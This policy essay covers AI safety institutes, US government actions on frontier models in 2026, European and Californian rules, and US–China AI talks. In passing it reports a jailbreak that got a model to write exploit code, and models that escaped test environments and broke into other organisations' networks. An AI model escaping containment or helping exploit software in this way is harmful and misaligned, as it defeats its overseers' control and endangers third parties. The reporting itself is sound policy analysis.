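The permanent UN body held its organizational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as an open forum for discussions led by states. The body replaces a series of temporary groups, each of which needed a new mandate from the General Assembly.

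UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that delegates in July worried about ransomware, undersea cables, AI that speeds up the search for software flaws, and criminal groups that act for governments. Chernenko, who covered the meeting for Kommersant, reports that officials instead saw the greatest danger in the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. States still disagree, as they did in 1998, about what information security means.

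Members have set up two smaller groups. Australia and Egypt lead one on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead one on helping countries protect it. In July, several states complained that others had blocked outside experts from taking part. Those in favour of blocking them said that the rules allow it and that it keeps politics out of the discussion. The mechanism decides by consensus and has no power to investigate an attack or say who carried it out.

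## AI safety institutes and the arrival of the security agencies

The American military has paid for research on artificial intelligence for most of the field's history. The Pentagon's research agency began funding it in the early 1960s, and in 1983 launched a large programme whose goals included a driverless army vehicle and a computer assistant for fighter pilots. Under a strict reading of the first marker, AI became a security matter decades before it could do much harm. A more useful date is when armed forces adopted the current kind of AI, neural networks that learn from large amounts of data.

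In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to find people and vehicles automatically in drone video, because the Pentagon had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Three months later China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan called on civilian and military developers to share their work.

Security agencies gained a say in the sale of AI chips, the technology's main input, on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. Commerce is a civilian department, but the Defense Department helps it review licence applications.

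The open race is harder to date because people talked about one before governments acted as though they were in one. *Mainframes* (2020), a study by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years. It found that a growing number described AI as a contest, but that these made up a shrinking share of all articles about AI. Matching policies came after the chip controls. China put more state money into its own chip industry, and by 2023, when it restricted exports of two metals that chipmakers need, AI met all three markers.

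### Bletchley and the first institutes

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The declaration set no rules and created no body. But Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

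Neither institute could make a company do anything. In August 2024 the American one, part of the standards institute NIST, signed agreements with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results and did not cover other frontier companies. The institutes count as safety institutions only in the weakest sense, because they needed a developer's consent to examine its models.

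The main American rule with legal force relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. On 30 October 2023 President Biden used the act to order companies to report when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Security officials were also involved in the British institute from the start. The director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, sat on the advisory board of the task force from which the institute grew.

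| Date | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Project Maven begins | |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national plan | |
| October 2022 | US controls on chip exports | |
| September 2023 | The NSA announces an AI Security Center | |
| November 2023 | | British and American institutes |
| August 2024 | | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| January 2026 | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
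| June 2026 | The NSA gains a formal role in reviewing models, and Commerce restricts two of them | |

The institutes were founded six and a half years after Project Maven began. But an institute founded before Maven would have had no frontier models to examine, because the transformer, the design behind them, appeared in June 2017, two months after the project began. By these markers, there was never a time when anyone could have built oversight of frontier models before AI became a security matter, so the chance to do so could not have ended in 2022 or 2023, as some people say.

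A fairer test of the claim is when security agencies gained authority over the models themselves. The claim assumes that secrecy and rivalry will shut examiners out, which had not happened in 2023 because private companies built the models and sold them to the public. The Biden administration wrote an export rule for the models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 before it took effect. No security agency had a formal role in releases until June 2026. By that measure, the institutes were set up two and a half years before the security agencies arrived, so their record can be used to test whether early institutions last.

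### What happened to the institutes

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crime and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute nevertheless continued much of its earlier work, including publishing its research. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it also helped test the safeguards on a new Anthropic model in the weeks before the model's release in June 2026.

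The American institute fared worse. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

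Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could now alter or suppress its findings. Others think the connection might bring the centre more attention and money. The second view has some basis, since a body with $10 million and no legal powers has little independence already. But if only the US government can read the test results, they don't help the public or foreign governments judge whether a model is safe.

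Both institutes took up security work, but only one went quiet, so the security label alone cannot explain the difference. Funding and political support probably explain more of it. Neither institute has its own statute, so both depend on ministers choosing to support them.

Newer institutes may focus on security from the start. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI safety institute and seems to have had mainly cyber security in mind. The institute's first staff are to come from two civilian agencies, one for information security and one for telecommunications networks. A government official has since suggested a broader role for the institute.

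### The Pentagon and its supplier

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sold them to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic challenged the label in court.

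The Pentagon made a serious argument that elected governments, not their contractors, should decide how armed forces fight. That is a good reason for Congress to write the limits, but Congress had not written any. A supplier's contract was therefore among the few outside limits on how the Pentagon could use a frontier model. The department's response closely fits the usual claim about timing, because it treated a modest restriction as a threat once it depended on the technology. Other suppliers will have noticed how the government treated Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

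### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Although no law required it to, the company withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organizations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. The announcement alarmed the government, and officials began working on a way to see such models early.

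President Trump signed the result on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of Executive Order 14409, sets up a process in several steps:

- Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
- The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
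- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer. Developers do not have to take part. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser, secured that limit because he thought licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator.

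The order is much narrower than the Bletchley declaration. Its tests measure only cyber abilities, so being able to help make a biological weapon, or tending to escape its operators' control, would not make a model qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyber attacks. Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

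Some observers considered the order more significant than its wording suggests. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that any later mandatory system would need to be built on a government test that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is a good point, but a regulator that wanted to act openly would have to declassify or replace a classified test.

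### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg story carried by News Times, 2026).

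Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. It was the first time the American government had taken a frontier model off the market.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is both a large investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary, and that the letter followed a 24-hour scramble. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems.

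Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every other model it tested could write the same code. Most public information about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it minor, and the government has published no evidence of its own. But Anthropic named the models it tested, including some made by rivals, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check its findings.

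The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 was back in use the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and quick warnings about new jailbreaks.

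The legal basis for the order was weak. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still export freely. In a letter dated 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked what evidence Commerce had of a risk of "military intelligence end use", which the regulation appeared to require (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but it is unclear whether this applies to someone who types a question into a model running on an American server. Rasser, citing an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

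Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that none needed to. Asked who had assessed the model, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI had judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers and the officials who stopped the model reached different conclusions, and without a published record outsiders cannot tell why.

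### Voluntary, with tools in reserve

In late June the White House then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch, though by the official's account Anthropic had received one two weeks earlier and refused it. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got the model on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The government cleared a wider release around 8 July.

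Altman had good reason to comply. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary system, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. Legal scholars had argued in Just Security that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit system that no law authorized. But if a company agrees to a request, there is nothing for a court to block, and few companies would want to spend months in court while a rival's model was on sale.

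The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies can submit closed models, which they keep on their own servers, for review under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly places no restrictions on released open models, whose weights anyone can download. Several of the best open models are Chinese. Nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, so the review covers only the models that a government could most easily stop later.

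The White House briefed a handful of technology companies on the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for a copy under freedom of information law and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, complained that the pages revealed very little of the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether companies that joined could still share their models with foreign governments. That last question matters to the British institute, which depends on companies' consent for its access.

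### A power to stop, and how officials used it

The argument for involving security agencies is that they got results. The institutes had tested models for two and a half years but had no power to stop one. Once officials treated a model as a security problem, they took it off the market in an evening and persuaded a second company to delay its launch. This is hard to reconcile with the view that safety work becomes impossible after security agencies arrive. The government also did not need to build anything first, because it could use the export law, which Congress had passed in 2018 for other purposes.

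Critics across the political spectrum describe the same events as the worst kind of licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation wrote in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion and worried about favouritism. With no public rules, a president could let one party but not the other use a new model before an election, or hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's. Some critics think the June order was punishment for the earlier Pentagon dispute. Nobody has proved this, but the government has not published the evidence that would rule it out.

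Rasser, writing in July for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, accepts that the government may need to stop a model but objects to how it did so. He proposes creating an agency by law to review the security risks of frontier models. It would have emergency powers, proper funding, and protection from industry and politicians. He answers the objection that companies would capture such an agency by arguing that what happened in June already looked like capture, since one company's unvalidated claim may have led to the shutdown of another company's product.

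His argument is the most convincing of these, and the nuclear record supports it. Sagan found that units in charge of nuclear weapons hid errors when reporting them would hurt careers. An AI company that can lose its main product over a single reported flaw has a similar reason to keep quiet, unless it knows in advance which flaws will count. Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks quickly is some evidence against this, but it is weak evidence of what companies will do later because Anthropic made the promise to get a product back on sale. So the arbitrariness is a safety problem as well as an injustice to the company. Commerce can now stop models without a published standard for doing so, while CAISI, which has the expertise to test them, has no power to act.

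Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set by law. Members of Congress proposed several versions of such a process in the summer of 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish risk reports and hire licensed outside auditors. CAISI gets a basis in law. States lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years |
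| FRONTIER Act (July) | Creates federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Homeland Security Department can order emergency action |

The third bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This is the pattern Wilkinson and colleagues described, in which a failure makes action politically possible. But no bill had become law by September, when IAPP thought the chance of any AI safety law before the November elections was remote.

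### The civilian rules in Europe and California

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and governments added rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. The law entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, companies that sell the most powerful models in Europe have had to test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold for these duties is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that spells out the duties, but Meta refused.

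On 2 August 2026, the day after the American framework's deadline, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The EU passed the law allowing it to stop a frontier model two years before Lutnick's letter, and that law included published grounds and a right of appeal to the courts. But the EU could not use this power until after the American government had used its own.

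California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and follow what they publish. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who warn of such dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation but cannot block a release.

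| | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main authority | The NSA and other federal agencies | The European Commission | The state attorney general and emergency office |
| Dangers covered | Cyber attacks | Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and other severe risks | Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control |
| Developers must take part | No | Yes | Yes |
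| Power to stop a model | None, though Commerce used export law | Yes | No |
| Rules published | The order only | Yes | Yes |

These laws show that governments could still write civilian rules after AI had met every marker of a security matter, partly by exempting the most sensitive uses. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Similarly, the rules biologists made after Asilomar governed civilian laboratories but did not cover the weapons programme.

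Both sets of rules are under pressure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, by up to 16 months, though the duties on frontier models stayed in place. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The three-year clause in the draft Great American AI Act is the more serious threat to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the clause targets state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

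### Whether race talk blocks regulation

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could encourage governments to cut corners on safety, even if no real race existed, and could make it harder to discuss risks openly. Their argument was conceptual, and they presented no data on whether such talk changed policy.

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng studied how China's central government talks about AI. He concluded that officials present it as a security matter largely to mobilize domestic groups, including local governments, companies and scholars, and that this could hurt China's own aims by making foreigners more wary of working with it. If Zeng is right, the audience that Copenhagen scholars look for partly consists of officials and firms competing for state money. American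 and Chinese leaders can use similar language for quite different domestic purposes, which fits the earlier three-way comparison's finding that threat language converges while administrative practice does not.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the most direct case that talk of an AI race blocks regulation. It argues that governments have given up oversight in return for three promises that cannot be kept. The first is a lasting lead, but the essay reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is faster innovation, though clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is greater security, but enemies and terrorists can also use powerful models with weak safeguards.

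The American record of 2026 supports part of this. An early draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government 90 days with a new model. According to Lawfare, the loudest public objection was that this would slow American companies in the race with China. The version Trump signed allowed 30 days. Ten days later, his administration took two of the country's best models off the market, which no regulator had done before. Arguments about the race weakened the general rule but did not prevent a sudden, improvised intervention against one company.

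Fear of China, which was the argument for a shorter review in May, can also support regulation. On 3 August five senators wrote to the administration that unpredictable shutdowns would drive customers to Chinese models (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company had roughly doubled after the June order. The senators proposed a public review process set by law, arguing that customers at home and abroad would hesitate to build on American models that might vanish overnight.

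## US–China talks on AI and whether the time for agreement has passed

In 2026 American officials warned that long safety reviews would help China, while their government was negotiating with China about the dangers of AI. Any agreement comes late by the three markers used here, because AI had met them all by 2023 and the two governments held their first official talks on it in May 2024. The talks therefore test whether rivals can still agree on something useful about AI after a race has begun.

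### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

Six months later, in Lima, the presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was planning to give that decision to a machine, so the statement required as little of them as the ban on bombs in orbit had required of the superpowers. It also covers only the launch decision itself. Armed forces can still use AI to interpret radar data or recommend targets, and an officer or president may order a launch because they trust a false warning from software. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China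 Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that using AI in the military decisions of two nuclear powers creates new and possibly destabilizing risks. She notes that China acknowledged the danger of miscalculation in an official paper in 2021.

### The accord of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. The talks took about four months to start. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

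Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still uses "artificial intelligence" but otherwise gives the same account.

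Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. She does not call them arms control, because they limit nothing and come with no verification or enforcement. They do not count as safety institutions here, because neither has the authority to examine or stop a model.

In 2024, diplomats and White House security staff ran the talks. This time, the talks took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That may help, because trade officials meet often and have tariffs to bargain with. But a breakdown of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, could also disrupt the AI talks.

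### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government has said publicly what would trigger an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) added that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Bessent had said earlier that month only that the two governments were setting up direct channels so that either could warn the other of a serious incident in time.

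The United States and the Soviet Union made more specific agreements during the Cold War. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In 1971 they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that listed when each had to warn the other.

| | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, as announced in 2026 |
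|---|---|---|
| What requires a warning | An unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems; planned missile launches towards the other country | "SI incidents", with no definition |
| How urgent warnings travel | The direct line between the two governments | A bilateral channel, with no named staff |
| What has to follow | The state whose weapon is involved tries to make it harmless or destroy it | Not stated |
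| Verification | None | None |

The 1971 agreement did not need inspectors because a government that has lost control of a weapon wants its rival to know it was an accident. An AI incident can create the same motive. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into a foreign company's network, the victim may mistake this for a deliberate attack, so an early warning would help both countries.

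The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several such incidents from that summer. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems, and models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Private companies made all of these models, and a government can pass on only what a company has told it. California's law allows 15 days for most incident reports, which is far too long for a warning meant to prevent retaliation. A prompt international alert therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own government, which US federal law does not yet require.

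China might also fail to answer in a crisis. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such dialogues last if officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical value in meeting. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary.

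CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military communications. That work may matter more than the AI channel in an emergency, since the first sign of an AI accident could look like an ordinary cyberattack and reach military commanders first.

### Shenzhen and the chip rules

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

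The agreement goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent described its terms in two ways. He said humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and also that AI should not act alone in major military actions, without saying which actions are major. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. That same night in Geneva, the conference on autonomous weapons dropped its commitment to negotiate binding rules, after the United States had argued for voluntary ones.

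Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese organizations rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the talks. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

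Trump opposed global rules for AI at the Shenzhen summit. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same position in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Rivals have negotiated while competing before, as the superpowers did over weapons in space. But the chip rules make it harder to agree on limits to computing power, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has more reason to see such limits as a way of keeping it behind.

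The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thinks both sides prefer easier subjects, such as farm trade, to AI and chips. The known topics for Miami are mostly tariffs and the future of the truce. A wider agreement on AI there looks unlikely. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had emptied the summit's agenda, and Stan adds that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

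### The United Nations panel and the July dialogue

The UN process includes far more countries but leaves out military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a series of meetings for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They review research each year and do not prescribe policies. The Assembly appointed them, including two Americans and two Chinese, in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

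The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 and had no power to adopt binding rules. In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues credit the UN with considerable effort but argue that it cannot override powerful states, lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up, and risks weakening any text until everyone can accept it.

Joint science can still be useful to rivals. In 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of about 180 stations to detect nuclear tests. New data soon showed that they had been too optimistic about detecting small underground explosions, and the governments needed five more years to agree on a treaty. But the experts had given the governments a common starting point for arguing about what each side could detect. The UN panel might do the same for the US and China on AI, though it would have to avoid the military questions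 that worry them most.

China has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to an analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, some people in Washington see the organization as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition for securing technology supply chains. The analysis also found that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue and that mistrust between them has grown.

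### What the companies have tried

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. They wanted a way to slow this research if necessary, which is a more modest request than an immediate pause.

Some company leaders made similar commitments in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing the development of frontier models so that safety research could catch up, and the German Marshall Fund reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. No outside body could enforce these voluntary commitments.

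American competition law makes firmer promises risky. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. A company can legally slow down by itself, but it may be breaking the law if it promises to slow down only if its rivals do too. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for one.

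On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had already made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slowing down AI (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, but even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to each other.

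An exemption would remove this obstacle, but most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal one. They welcomed guidance from regulators instead. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, already gives competitors a legal defence if they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. Congress mainly wanted to help companies produce more in an emergency, though, and it is unclear whether the defence would cover an agreement to go slower.

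A company acting alone doesn't have this problem. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

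The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. The estimate comes from a model, but a small effect is plausible when one company postpones one stage of its work and its competitors carry on.

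The delay may be more useful as a signal, because giving up something valuable is more convincing than making a statement. But neither competitors nor the Chinese government can easily check what Anthropic does with its computers during the delay.

### The case that the window has closed

In a paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues consider cooperation on AI close to impossible for now. They argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods. They add that both countries hope for an advantage no rival could match, so each sees losing the race as a threat to its survival. The paper expects lasting rules to emerge only after a crisis.

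Parts of this account are out of date. The paper describes an American government that prefers to shield its industry from any regulation, but in June 2026 that government took two models off the market. It also describes global discussions as stalled, but the two powers have since agreed to a dialogue. The paper's central claim still stands, because nothing they agreed to in September or November limits either country or allows inspections. A binding limit on training or deployment, with checks that both governments accepted, would prove it wrong.

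The argument about inspection also doesn't apply to every kind of agreement. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips and a lot of electricity, and satellites can see the data centres. An agreement to limit new data centres or the number of chips in them would not require anyone to reveal model weights. However, a data centre training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions from the outside, so these checks would suit a limit on building better than a pause in training. The 1963 test ban was likewise limited to what each side could detect from a distance.

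### Small openings

Other analysts share these low expectations but think talks are worth the effort. The German Marshall Fund article attributes the pessimism to recent talks that produced little but frustration. It argues that the two governments should start building the channels they will need once the risks are harder to ignore. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly.

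The institute has also published *Ahead of Beijing*, in which Kelly, Beall and Elmgren look for common cause with China on loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction. Kelly has served on the National Security Council staff, and Beall led AI strategy at a Pentagon centre. So some of the pressure for safety talks comes from people who worked in the security agencies, which is not what the usual claim about timing would lead one to expect.

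The two countries could begin shared technical work with subjects on which they already say similar things. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can see how they work. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts also see room for cooperation on cyber security and crisis management. The two countries may still act differently on these subjects despite using similar wording, but cooperating on them would not require either side to give up a lead.

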